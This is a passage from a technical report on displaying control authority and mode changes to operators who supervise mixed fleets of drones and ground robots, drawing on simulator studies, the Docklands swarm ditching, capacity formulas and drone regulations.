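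2. "HOLD armed" appears if the vehicle has accepted the command but is waiting for a condition, with the condition beside it.
3. HOLD replaces the old mode only when the vehicle reports that it is in that mode.

If no report arrives within a few seconds, the message should change to something like "HOLD not confirmed. Last reported: RETURN, 14:05:12." If the vehicle refuses the command, the message should include the reason.

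The position of a physical switch can also differ from the vehicle's active mode. After an outage, an ArduPilot quadcopter's switch can still be set to loiter while the aircraft flies home. For airliner autopilots, section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness regulations does not accept a selector switch's position as a mode indication, and it requires the indication to include armed modes as well as the active one. The track of Korean Air Lines 007 is consistent with the crew having armed a navigation mode that never engaged.

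### The ground robot's return

Suppose the operator is steering the ground robot round a yard at 14:01. Its battery falls by two percentage points a minute. At 25 per cent, the software takes over the steering and drives the robot back to base. The operator can cancel the return until the battery reaches 15 per cent. At 14:06 a building blocks the radio. The crew has set the lost-link action to return as well, so the outage does not change what the robot does. A persistent display could show the following.

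| | 14:01, before the return | 14:05, returning | 14:08:30, no data since 14:06 | 14:11, back at base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | You | Software | Software, at 14:06 | Nobody |
| Who may take the steering | Software, at 25% battery | You, with CANCEL, until 15% | Probably nobody | You, after a battery change |
| Camera | You | You | No contact | You |
| Goal | Follow your stick | Drive to base | Driving to base, at 14:06 | Stay parked |
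| Next change | Return starts about 14:03 | CANCEL stops working about 14:08 | Due at base about 14:10 | None until you select a mode |
| Battery | 29% | 21% | 19% at 14:06, about 14% now | 11% |
| Age of data | Live | Live | 2 min 30 s | Live |

The third column shows why the age of the data matters. A frozen screen would still show 19 per cent and a working cancel button. After two and a half minutes of losing two points a minute, the battery would be at about 14 per cent, below the limit. If the operator presses CANCEL when the link recovers, it will probably do nothing.

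The display has to mark both the 14 per cent figure and the arrival time as estimates, since the robot may have used more or less power than usual, or a fallen branch could have stopped it behind the building. Keeping the last reported values, greyed out and with their times, gives the operator more to reason from than a blank panel would.

The age of each measurement should be counted from when the robot took it. If it is counted from when the message reached the ground station, a message that spent 20 seconds in a queue will look fresh. Video and status data need separate ages, because one can freeze while the other keeps updating.

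### Labels, scales, timelines and sentences

Designers have several ways to present this information. Here is how each might look for the ground robot at 14:05.

| Design | What the operator sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mode label | RETURN | Whether the operator can stop the return, and what happens next |
| Autonomy-level scale | Level 4 of 5 | What the robot is doing and what the stick does |
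| Display organised by function | Steering: software. Camera: you. | The goal and the next change |
| Timeline | 14:08 CANCEL stops working. 14:10 arrives at base. | Who controls the camera, and changes with no predictable time |
| Plain statement | "Driving to base. Stick won't stop it. CANCEL will, until 15%." | Who controls the camera |

The autonomy-level scale is the weakest for this purpose because a robot following its stored route and one returning home can have the same level. A display organised by function shows authority most directly, and it needs only the robot's goal and next change added to cover the rest.

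A screen can also be organised around tasks. On the US Air Force's IMPACT control station, the operator calls a "play", such as watching a gate, and the software proposes a vehicle and a route. This makes each vehicle's purpose clear, but the screen still needs an entry showing who controls each vehicle's steering, so that the operator can tell whether the stick will work.

Timelines suit changes that depend on the clock, the battery or the distance travelled. Changes triggered by events such as meeting an obstacle have no predictable time, so they have to appear as conditions, such as "If blocked: stops and asks you." A timeline's predictions can also be wrong. According to *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, ordinary cockpit indications of the flight path assume constant conditions, so they can mislead pilots while an aircraft is slowing down. NASA's Langley Research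 Center built a display that calculates the next five minutes of the path from what the automation is doing and is set to do, and ten airline crews used it in a simulator. The ground robot's predicted arrival time can likewise be wrong if the software assumes a constant speed and the robot then meets a slope.

Plain statements need the least interpretation, but reading them for four vehicles is slow. A practical compromise is to show one short line per function for every vehicle and full sentences only for the selected vehicle.

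### Mumaw's interpreter display

Airliner cockpits show how hard it can be to get a better display into service. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, writes that researchers have known the flaws of autopilot interfaces for more than three decades, and that a handful of redesigns reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Yet the interfaces in the newest airliners have changed little, which he blames on economics. Manufacturers want pilots to move between versions of an aircraft on the same licence rating, and a new interface adds training costs and the risk that regulators won't certify it.

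His "plan B" is to leave the existing panels alone and add a small display, which airlines could fit to aircraft already in service. He calls it an interpreter because it translates the automation's modes into behaviour. A mode annunciator shows a name, such as VNAV ALT, and the pilot has to remember what that mode does. The interpreter shows, in simple graphics, what the aircraft is doing now and what it will do next. For the nine 747 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing, it might have shown a level line running past the planned descent point.

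Mumaw describes only initial evaluations of the display. *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (Etherington, Mumaw and colleagues, 2020) reports a related simulator study at NASA Langley, which compared two new displays with a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787. One, called "Automation Does What?", concerned the aircraft's path, and the other showed how the automation was configured. The researchers collected pilots' comments, eye-tracking data and flight data.

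The drawback of the retrofit is that the old labels remain, so pilots have one more place to look. Most robot makers are not tied to a licence rating shared with older models, so they can replace the mode label with the plain description.

### What the tests measured

Researchers testing displays for uncrewed vehicles have mostly asked whether people know the vehicle's state, how hard they are working and whether they like the display. They have asked few questions about who has control.

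Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested displays for a US Army ground robot that would accompany soldiers on foot. Forty-five students watched a simulated robot follow a fixed path and answered questions about it. The researchers divided them into three equal groups:

- The first group saw icons for the current state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications.
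- The second also saw zones on the map that would help or hinder the robot, such as rough terrain or radio jamming.
- The third also saw how certain each zone was, and a second set of icons predicting the robot's state at the end of the route.

| Average | Current state | With zones | With zones and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions all groups could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
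| Workload, out of 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

A combined statistical test found some difference in the answers, but no two groups differed significantly in direct comparisons. Workload and usability did not differ significantly either. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Boyce and colleagues describe it as better suited to guiding later work.

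When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people in the third group named the current-state icons and none named the predictions. This is weak evidence against showing what will happen next, because the participants could only watch and had no reason to plan around a prediction, as an operator about to start a close inspection would. The predictions were also about the robot's condition rather than its next mode. The researchers didn't ask participants who was steering or who could take over.

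*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, comes closer to the four-vehicle case. It is a mixed-reality interface for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The operator's headset shows a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones flying through it, a flat map, a text board listing every drone and a control panel for the selected drone. A drone can inspect by itself, follow waypoints the operator places, or fly under manual control. When the operator takes manual control, the drone turns yellow in the miniature city and on the flat map, and the text board and control panel read "Manual". The operator can fly only one drone manually at a time, while the others continue by themselves.

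Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, flew seven-minute simulated missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the interface and asked the pilots about the inspection's progress and the drones' state.

| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the state of the drones, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
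| Score on the progress of the inspection, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As fleets grew, pilots lost track of the drones much sooner than they lost track of the job. Fleet size may not be the only cause, because the simulation also produced more GPS failures in larger fleets. Six pilots are also too few for precise estimates.

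The questions about the drones covered how many had stopped their automatic work, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute. One possible reason for stopping was that the pilot had taken manual control, so the scores depend slightly on knowing who was flying, although the pilot had made that change only a moment earlier. No question tested whether pilots knew when they could take back control of a drone or what a control would do.

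Xu and colleagues conclude that the interface makes changes of control mode clearer. They base this on interviews with pilots and observations of their work. Several pilots liked that they could go from the alert to the drone, take control and then return to the overview. This evidence is useful for judging how convenient switching is, but a pilot who switches smoothly can still be wrong about what the software will do next.

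### Mixed reality and lights on the vehicle

The test did not compare FleetScape with another interface, so it does not show whether the headset helped. The same map, text board and yellow markings might have worked as well on ordinary monitors. Pilots had trouble selecting moving drones when several were close together, and went back to the text board to select them. Earlier versions automatically turned and zoomed the miniature city to follow a selected drone. Pilots said this made them lose their overview, so the final version moved the view more gently.

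A three-dimensional picture can also look more accurate than the data behind it. The simulation was designed to give the interface inaccurate positions during GPS failures. Pilots then used the miniature drones only as a rough guide and relied on the camera for precise flying.

In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) propose using mixed reality to show who has authority over a robot. They imagine a robot that helps nurses lift or hold a patient's limb. A nurse, a doctor and a trainee may all be talking near it, and it has to respond only to whoever is entitled to command it. The display would show who that person is, which actions they control, which actions are waiting for approval and how someone can override the robot. It would also show whether the robot is acting by itself, waiting for approval, following a limit set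 by a person, or moving cautiously because its sensor data is uncertain.

These categories would be useful on any screen. Grubert and colleagues say that ordinary displays can also show control modes, and that mixed reality has an advantage mainly when the information belongs to a place, such as the path an arm will take past a patient's face. They expect visible control relations to reduce mode confusion, but they propose this as part of a research agenda and have not measured the benefit. For the operator of four distant vehicles, a line of text would be enough for the steering entry, because it doesn't need to appear at a particular place.

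A light on the vehicle would help people who can't see the operator's screen, such as a technician beside the ground robot who may need to know whether it is about to drive off. One colour could mean that a person is steering and another that the software is. The light would keep working during a radio outage, when the operator's screen is out of date. But a light can't easily show that CANCEL works until 15 per cent, people have to learn its colours, and bright sun or colour blindness may hide the difference between them. It also doesn't help a remote operator who can't see the vehicle. This case for lights rests on reasoning alone, so a designer would need to test whether bystanders read them correctly.

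### The objection that nobody will read it

Answering five questions about each of two functions on four vehicles takes 40 entries. Most operators in the French ground-robot experiment missed a flashing label, so operators may not read 40 entries either.

Some evidence suggests that added information can do harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do several desktop tasks at once while software took over some of the work when it estimated that they were overloaded. The screen showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in only some sessions. This information increased the aviators' workload, and they understood and predicted the situation better without it. Letting them choose when to hand over a task also helped them keep track of what was happening. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving such information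 selectively or on demand.

The experiment did not involve remote vehicles. The fuller display also combined state with reasons, so we can't tell which of the two added the work. Reasons can often wait until the operator asks for them, but authority is harder to provide on demand, because an operator who wrongly believes the quadcopter is hovering has no reason to ask who is flying it.

A designer can instead shorten the display. Most of the 40 entries are predictable most of the time. Data that is live needs no entry beyond the absence of a warning, and a camera that stays with the operator all day needs one only when that changes. For the ground robot at 14:05, this leaves one line:

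**GROUND ROBOT: software steering to base. CANCEL until 15% (about 14:08).**

Four such lines fit beside a map. The steering entry for the selected vehicle could also appear at the edge of its video, since the operators who missed the low battery rarely looked away from the video. This placement would need testing, because they might not have read the entry there.

One FleetScape pilot switched off the cloud of scanned points because it cluttered the view. Another confused the points with the planned waypoints, which made the drones' behaviour harder to follow. Letting operators hide scan data is reasonable, but the steering entry and the age of the data should stay on the screen.

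### Acceptance criteria

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer 14 rules of thumb for machines that share work with people. They drew a first set from 120 articles and revised it twice after a total of 21 practitioners had used the rules to assess real designs. Several rules apply directly to authority displays. The tests proposed in the table below are based on those rules, NASA's standard for human-system design and the US autopilot regulation.

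| Test | Basis |
|---|---|
| The current mode is always visible, and the display also shows what the mode is for and what will end it | Heuristic on modes and mode changes |
| Every mode change produces a notice separate from the status display | NASA standard |
| Requested, armed and active modes look different, and the active mode comes from the vehicle's own report | Autopilot regulation |
| Operators can say what the vehicle will do next, using the display alone | Heuristic on predictable behaviour |
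| Each value shows its age once it is no longer live, and estimates look different from reports | Heuristic on data in context |
| Operators can compare what the software has assumed with independent evidence, such as its map position with the video | Heuristic on misalignment |
| Operators can still pick out the steering entry when several alarms are active | Heuristic on distinguishable signals |
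| Operators can take full control, or the display shows that they can't | Heuristic on deferring to people |

The sixth test covers a fault that the software can't report. If mud covers the ground robot's sensor, the software may register an obstacle and stop the robot, and every entry on the authority display will still be correct. The operator can discover the mistake only by seeing the supposed obstacle next to a picture of a clear road.

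The last test departs from the original rule, under which people must always be able to take full control. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose software kept pushing the nose down despite the pilots' efforts to raise it in two crashes that killed 346 people. The bridge quadcopter's locked return breaks the rule to stop an operator from draining the battery in flight. An assessor who accepts that exception should ask for the reason in writing and for evidence that the battery reading is reliable.

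A display can pass all eight tests and still leave operators confused. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the rules need testing in practice, and inspecting a display shows only that the information is there. The fourth and seventh tests therefore need people who did not design the display, working at the pace of a real mission. NASA's *Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2019) gives particular weight to attention, awareness and understanding.

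## Supervising many different vehicles in different modes

Suppose a radio relay mast fails during the bridge mission and all four vehicles lose their link. The first quadcopter flies home. The second hovers for five seconds and then flies home too. The fixed-wing aircraft circles, and the ground robot stops. One fault has caused five indirect transitions. Until the link returns, the operator has to remember four different lost-link settings to work out where each vehicle is.

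### How missed changes add up

Suppose an operator supervises 12 vehicles, each vehicle makes four indirect transitions an hour, and the operator misses 20 per cent of them:

12 × 4 × 0.2 = 9.6 missed changes an hour

If the operator takes ten minutes on average to discover each missed change, they will be mistaken about the mode of 9.6 × 10/60 = 1.6 vehicles on average at any moment. These figures are invented, but a 20 per cent miss rate is not pessimistic. Airline pilots in the 747-400 study had only one aircraft to watch, and they still failed to look at more than 30 per cent of mode changes within twenty seconds.

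If each of the 48 changes in an hour independently has a 20 per cent chance of being missed, the chance of missing none of them is 0.8⁴⁸, or about 1 in 45,000.

A shared cause such as the failed mast breaks this assumption, because it makes many vehicles change mode together. An operator who is busy steering one vehicle may miss all the changes. If the overall miss rate remains 20 per cent, misses still average 9.6 an hour, but they come in bunches, and the quiet hours in between make the system look safer than it is.

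The miss rate probably also rises with fleet size, since the FleetScape pilots knew less about the state of their drones in larger fleets. If the operator of the 12 vehicles missed 40 per cent of changes instead of 20, the number of missed changes would double to 19.2 an hour.

Switching between vehicles also takes effort, because the operator has to work out where the new vehicle is, what its camera shows and what the stick will do. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a US Air Force Research Laboratory test of a display meant to make it easier to switch between two aircraft's cameras. The view rose high above the second aircraft and then descended to its camera, rather than cutting straight to the new picture. This delayed the new picture by several seconds but helped people decide which way to move the camera. The display helped them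 get their bearings but didn't tell them the aircraft's mode. A designer could use the same few seconds to show the new vehicle's mode and what the stick does in that mode.

### One label, several behaviours

In a mixed fleet, the same mode name can stand for different behaviour. The four-vehicle mission might have these differences:

| Label | Quadcopter | Fixed-wing aircraft | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|---|
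| HOLD | Hovers over one spot | Circles, so it needs clear air all round | Stops and uses little power |
| RETURN | Climbs, flies straight home and lands | Flies home and circles until someone lands it | Drives back, and may meet a closed gate |
| MANUAL, with the stick released | Drifts with the wind | Keeps flying forward | Stops |

An operator who has spent ten minutes driving the robot may let go of the fixed-wing aircraft's stick to pause it. Letting go pauses the robot, but the aircraft keeps flying. The operator knows that the aircraft is in MANUAL but misunderstands what MANUAL does on it.

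Different names for the same behaviour cause a milder problem. If one manufacturer's quadcopter shows HOLD and another's shows LOITER, the operator may look for a difference that doesn't exist. The two problems can combine, since "loiter" means hovering on some aircraft and circling on others.

Researchers have studied mixed fleets less than uniform ones. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2014) notes that earlier studies of one person controlling several vehicles had generally used identical ones. Those studies probably understate how hard it is to supervise a mixed fleet, because their operators had only one set of rules to remember.

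### Matching automation levels across tasks

Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues at the Air Force laboratory tested whether mixed levels of automation cause trouble even when the vehicles are alike. In their simulation, participants assigned new requests for pictures to aircraft during a mission, then changed the aircraft's routes accordingly. The researchers set the automation for each task either low, so that participants made more of the selections by hand, or high, so that software did many of the steps.

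People finished both tasks faster on average when the two levels matched than when one was high and the other low. Participants reported a fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Performance on several tasks was again better when the levels matched. Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode errors.

That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred mode awareness from people's performance. Someone who knows exactly which steps the software will do can still be slower when switching between two ways of working. The experiments also varied the level of automation between tasks, not between vehicles, so applying the result to a mixed fleet is an extrapolation.

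Matching levels of automation is also difficult. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether software that offers a choice of aircraft for a task is at the same level as software that offers a choice of routes. A quadcopter and a ground robot are even harder to compare. Setting everything to a high level has a drawback too, because participants with highly automated routing became complacent and missed a routing error after a series of correct routes.

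A designer can more easily standardize the rule for starting a transition across vehicles. Suppose the ground robot waits for consent before leaving its route, while the quadcopters leave theirs unless the operator vetoes the change. If the operator ignores both messages, the robot stays on its route but the quadcopters leave theirs. Using one rule for similar decisions on every vehicle prevents this inconsistency, provided each vehicle can safely wait.

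### How long a vehicle waits for attention

A missed change can leave a vehicle waiting for help that the operator doesn't know it needs. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, include this delay in a formula for the largest number of vehicles one person can manage. They start from an earlier formula for identical, independent robots:

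capacity = NT / IT + 1

*NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the person takes to bring it back up. Cummings and Mitchell add a waiting time, *WT*:

capacity = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle spends part of its waiting time in a queue while the operator is busy with another vehicle. The rest is due to lost situation awareness, when the operator hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs attention.

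Suppose each vehicle can go 9 minutes without attention and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time. Without waiting, the capacity is 9/1 + 1 = 10 vehicles. Now add half a minute of queueing and a minute and a half before the operator notices the problem:

capacity = 9 / (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) + 1 = 4 vehicles

Removing the queue would raise the capacity only to 4.6, but removing the delay in noticing would raise it to 7.

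Cummings and Mitchell found a similar pattern in a simulation where each person supervised four identical aircraft on a mission against air defences. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of lost situation awareness. In a highly automated version, which should have reduced queueing, delays in noticing tasks still lowered capacity by 36 per cent. Automation can therefore shorten tasks while operators remain slow to notice them.

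They present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a forecast. Even that limit may be too high when an operator can confuse modes. The formula counts the time a vehicle waits, but not the harm an operator does by sending it a command that suits another mode. It also assumes identical vehicles, but the operator of a mixed fleet may need more time with each one to recall its rules.

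### Watching fifteen aircraft and controlling three

The number of vehicles one person can handle depends on the task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, studied experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. They concluded that one operator could monitor the health of up to 15 aircraft, but could manage the missions and cameras of only three. A mode change matters more when the operator is managing missions and cameras, because that job involves giving commands, and the operator can give the wrong one.

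With more than three aircraft, teams generally did better than one person. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend effort on coordination. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) examines this coordination effort in a desktop simulation where several operators share several remotely piloted aircraft. A handover between colleagues is another point at which someone can take over a vehicle without knowing its mode.

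DARPA's OFFSET programme field-tested much larger mixed fleets. It aimed for swarms of up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots, and held its last exercise in 2021 at a US Army urban training site. A commander mostly assigned tactics to groups of vehicles instead of steering them individually. Julie Adams and her colleagues estimated one commander's workload during that exercise. The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions with a swarm of about 100 vehicles. This is good evidence that one person can direct such a swarm, but weak evidence about mode awareness, because a group can carry out a tactic while its commander is wrong about what several of its members are doing.

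### The Docklands swarm

On the evening of 14 July 2023, 427 of the 500 quadcopters in a light show ended up in Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne. This account follows the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). The pilot in command controlled the swarm from a laptop, and a copilot watched the sky and could take over stray aircraft with a hand controller.

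Each quadcopter had six modes. In guided mode, it flew its stored part of the show. In loiter mode, it held its position and height until it received another command. Return mode took it back to the launch point, and land mode brought it down where it was. In stabilised mode, a pilot flew it by hand without satellite positioning. The sixth mode was altitude hold. The pilot could select a mode for one aircraft or the whole swarm, and an aircraft could also change its own mode under certain conditions.

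| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch |
| 15 seconds after the first take-off | 45 aircraft report errors, and another 78 report that they are out of position over the next 30 seconds |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts moving towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot sends a loiter command without selecting any aircraft, so it fails |
| 18:31:48 | The pilot sends the command again, and it reaches every connected aircraft |
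| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to shut off the motors of an aircraft that has flown away |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The laptop loses its connection to almost 400 aircraft |

When the connections dropped, many aircraft showed loiter mode, as the pilot had commanded. Some were trying to return, and others, mostly those with critical errors, showed land mode. Seven of the aircraft that stayed connected were still trying to fly the show, and the pilot sent them home. The copilot asked whether they could land the rest, but the pilot could not select aircraft that were offline. Divers later recovered 236 aircraft from the harbour.

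The ATSB attributes the losses to wind, not to mode confusion. The wind exceeded the aircraft's limit of 8 metres per second shortly after launch and reached 18.5 as the swarm moved out over the harbour. The laptop displayed the wind speed, but neither pilot knew about this feature, which a software update had added. No alarm sounded when the wind passed the limit. The crew had also launched without testing the wind at the altitude of the show, although the company's wind plan allowed them to send up a single aircraft first. The ATSB adds that the pilot had an unusually heavy workload and was probably under pressure to go ahead.

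Better mode tracking would not have kept the aircraft in the air. A loiter command that worked five seconds earlier probably would not have either, because the wind was too strong for the aircraft to hold their position, as loiter requires. Landing them before they left the launch area might have saved many, but making that decision required knowing about the wind.

The accident is still useful evidence about modes in a large fleet. The first attempt at a swarm-wide command went to no aircraft because the pilot had selected none. The second attempt reached every connected aircraft, but less than a minute later the swarm was in at least four modes. The 500 aircraft were identical, so the mix of modes came entirely from their separate mode changes.

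A correct mode label could also mislead the pilot, because it showed what an aircraft was set to do but not whether it was succeeding. The manufacturer found that the motors could not provide enough lift, so aircraft that were set to hold their height slowly sank. Most of them still showed "L", for loiter, when the laptop lost contact with them.

The investigators' account of the modes is not entirely consistent. They say in their summary that failsafe modes brought down most of the aircraft, but when they analysed the screen recording, they found no sign that most of the aircraft had changed mode before the connection dropped. The company could download flight logs only from aircraft that had not gone under water, so it may be impossible to determine which mode many of the lost aircraft were in when they reached the harbour.

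### Five remedies and what they hide

Designers can make a fleet easier to follow by showing less about each vehicle, but every simplification leaves something out.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Common mode vocabulary | Remembering what labels mean | Differences in how each vehicle carries out the mode |
| Grouping vehicles by mode | Seeing the whole fleet at a glance | Vehicles that swap places between groups |
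| Showing exceptions only | Finding a fault quickly | Changes that the software treats as normal |
| Limiting simultaneous transitions | Keeping up with changes | A change that is waiting its turn |
| Listing which vehicles accepted a group command | Spotting the ones that didn't | Vehicles that accepted it but can't carry it out |

A common vocabulary works best if it separates a mode's purpose from the vehicle's behaviour. "WAITING" could cover the hovering quadcopter, the circling aircraft and the parked robot, which would help an operator who only wants to know which vehicles are available. But that label alone would not show that the aircraft needs clear airspace or that the quadcopter is draining its battery. A two-part label, such as "WAITING: circling", shows both purpose and behaviour but is longer.

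Ruff and Calhoun describe a prototype screen that groups vehicles by mission stage, with a large box for each stage and an icon in it for every vehicle at that stage. An operator can see at once that three vehicles are returning. But if one lands just as another turns for home, the box still contains three icons, and the operator won't see the change at a glance. The screen could mark each icon for a minute after it enters a new box. It would also need separate boxes for returns that the operator can cancel and returns that are locked.

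Porat and colleagues measured how marking abnormal values affected five operators, who each monitored five aircraft. The operators first compared numbers on the screen with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. They later used a display that showed all five aircraft together and marked each value as normal, a warning or a fault. The time to check one aircraft fell from 5 minutes to 2, and operators detected most faults within about 5 seconds. The same operators used both designs, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the gain.

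The marks did not help operators find the source of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average, or notice that an aircraft had left its route, which had taken 3 minutes. A failsafe that works as designed can look much like an aircraft leaving its route, because every health reading is normal while the aircraft flies somewhere unexpected. A display of exceptions therefore has to include indirect transitions as well as faults.

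Exceptions also stop being useful when there are too many. The Docklands software used colour to sort warnings by what the pilot had to do, and showed the aircraft's number and mode in each one. When more than 400 aircraft reported errors, the warnings did not all fit on the screen. A single message, "most of the swarm can't hold position", would have been more useful to the pilot than hundreds of separate entries.

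The crew can start limiting simultaneous transitions before take-off. If they launch both quadcopters together with equal batteries, both will probably reach the low-battery limit at about the same time. Launching them five minutes apart separates the two returns. During the mission, the software can also hold back changes that aren't urgent, such as new routes. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* supports this indirectly. It compared three rates at which software prompted people to consider new plans, and found that rapid replanning could raise workload and worsen overall system performance.

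A cap must never apply to transitions that can't wait, such as a return at the last battery limit. The screen also needs to show delayed changes. Otherwise, the operator may give a vehicle a long task just before its software changes the route.

### Sending one command to many vehicles

A group command needs two lists, one before the operator sends it and one afterwards. The button for sending the command could read "HOLD: 12 vehicles". With no vehicles selected, it would read "HOLD: 0 vehicles" and be disabled. The Docklands software reported failed commands in a pop-up window, but the pilot had to acknowledge it before doing anything else. A count on the button would give the same information before the failure, without adding a step in an emergency.

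After the operator sends the command, the screen should sort the vehicles by what they report:

**HOLD sent to 12. Holding: 6. Holding but losing height: 1. Returning, battery low: 2. No reply: 3.**

The second count is meant to reveal the problem that the letter "L" hid at Docklands. To produce it, the software has to compare each vehicle's position with what its mode should achieve. The three vehicles that didn't reply may have received the command, so the list needs to show when each one last reported its mode. It also has to keep updating, because a vehicle that accepts the command now can leave the mode a minute later.

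A command that is safe for one vehicle may be dangerous when sent to several at once. The Docklands quadcopters had no sensors for avoiding each other, so commanding the whole swarm to return would probably have caused many collisions. The ATSB's report describes return as the preferred option only for single aircraft or small groups. In the four-vehicle mission, "RETURN ALL" could bring both quadcopters and the fixed-wing aircraft over the launch point at the same time. The software should assign them different heights and arrival times, or reject the command and display the reason.

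One line per vehicle is probably enough for four vehicles, and hiding any of them saves little space. With several dozen, the display needs to group them and flag exceptions. The operator must then be able to open any group and see its individual vehicles, especially before sending a group command.

### Rules on one person operating several aircraft

Under current US rules, the operator in the bridge mission could not fly all three aircraft without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for that particular operation. Section 107.35 of Part 107 bans one person from operating several aircraft at once, according to ASSURE (2021), a research alliance for drone safety. The ground robot doesn't count towards the limit, but it still takes up the operator's attention.

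In August 2025, the FAA published its proposal for Part 108, a new regulation that would cover drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The agency would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that companies would have to employ an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. AirData, a drone software company, reads the proposal as letting one flight coordinator oversee several aircraft.

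Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule (DroneXL, 2026). The agency sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). On 3 December the rule was still under federal review as another deadline approached (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may differ from the proposal on who can oversee several aircraft, so a crew should plan under Part 107 and its waivers until the FAA publishes the new rule.

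Australia also requires special approval, and the Docklands company had it. The approval named the pilots who could fly several aircraft at once and required each aircraft to have a failsafe for a lost data link. An assessor should also ask the applicant to show how one pilot will learn that part of a fleet has changed mode, and what that pilot can still command when most of the links drop.

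## Measuring whether operators know the current mode

Before approving one person to supervise a mixed fleet, an assessor needs evidence that the person will know what each vehicle is doing. Asking operators to name the active mode is not enough, because an operator who correctly names it as RETURN can still be wrong about what the cancel button does.

### Four questions about one vehicle

A test has to cover both kinds of mode confusion, about which mode is active and about what that mode does. Suppose the first quadcopter is flying home with 20 per cent of its battery left, and the operator can cancel the return until the battery falls to 15 per cent.

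| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The active mode | What is the first quadcopter doing now, and why? | Flying home because its battery is low |
| Who holds each function | Who is choosing its path, and who is pointing its camera? | The software chooses the path, and I point the camera |
| What it will do next | What will it do at the launch point? | Land by itself |
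| What would change that | How could you stop the return, and until when? | Press CANCEL, until the battery reaches 15 per cent |

Open questions like these are better than "Is the first quadcopter flying home?" Operators can guess the answer to that question correctly half the time, and hearing it alerts them that the aircraft might be flying home. The tester should also ask about vehicles that have not changed mode. Otherwise operators learn that a question means the mode has changed.

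### Seven ways to measure

Testers can ask such questions in two ways. In SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the tester stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks the questions and then restarts the mission. The FleetScape pilots answered questions this way. In SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, the mission keeps running and the operator can look at the screens, so the tester times the answers. An operator who already knows which vehicle is returning will answer faster than one who has to search the screens.

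The other methods rely on what operators do, where they look or how they rate themselves.

| Method | What it can miss | How it disturbs the work |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during a pause (SAGAT) | Facts the operator would safely look up when needed | Interrupts the mission and hints at what to memorise |
| Questions during live work (SPAM) | Confusion that the operator clears up while looking for the answer | Adds a task and draws attention to one vehicle |
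| Time to detect a planted transition | What the operator thinks the new mode does | Makes people watch for changes if they have to report them |
| Commands that are wrong for the active mode | False beliefs that the operator never acts on | Not at all |
| Repeated overrides | People who leave the controls alone, and overrides made on purpose | Not at all |
| Gaze | Whether the operator took in what they looked at | Slightly, if the operator wears a tracker |
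| Self-ratings | Confusion that the operator doesn't know about | Little, if the tester waits until the end |

*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* treats mode awareness as the part of situation awareness that concerns the system. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) pools 14 earlier reviews and counts 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, most with limited evidence behind them. SAGAT has the most extensive evidence, but there are concerns about how practical it is to use.

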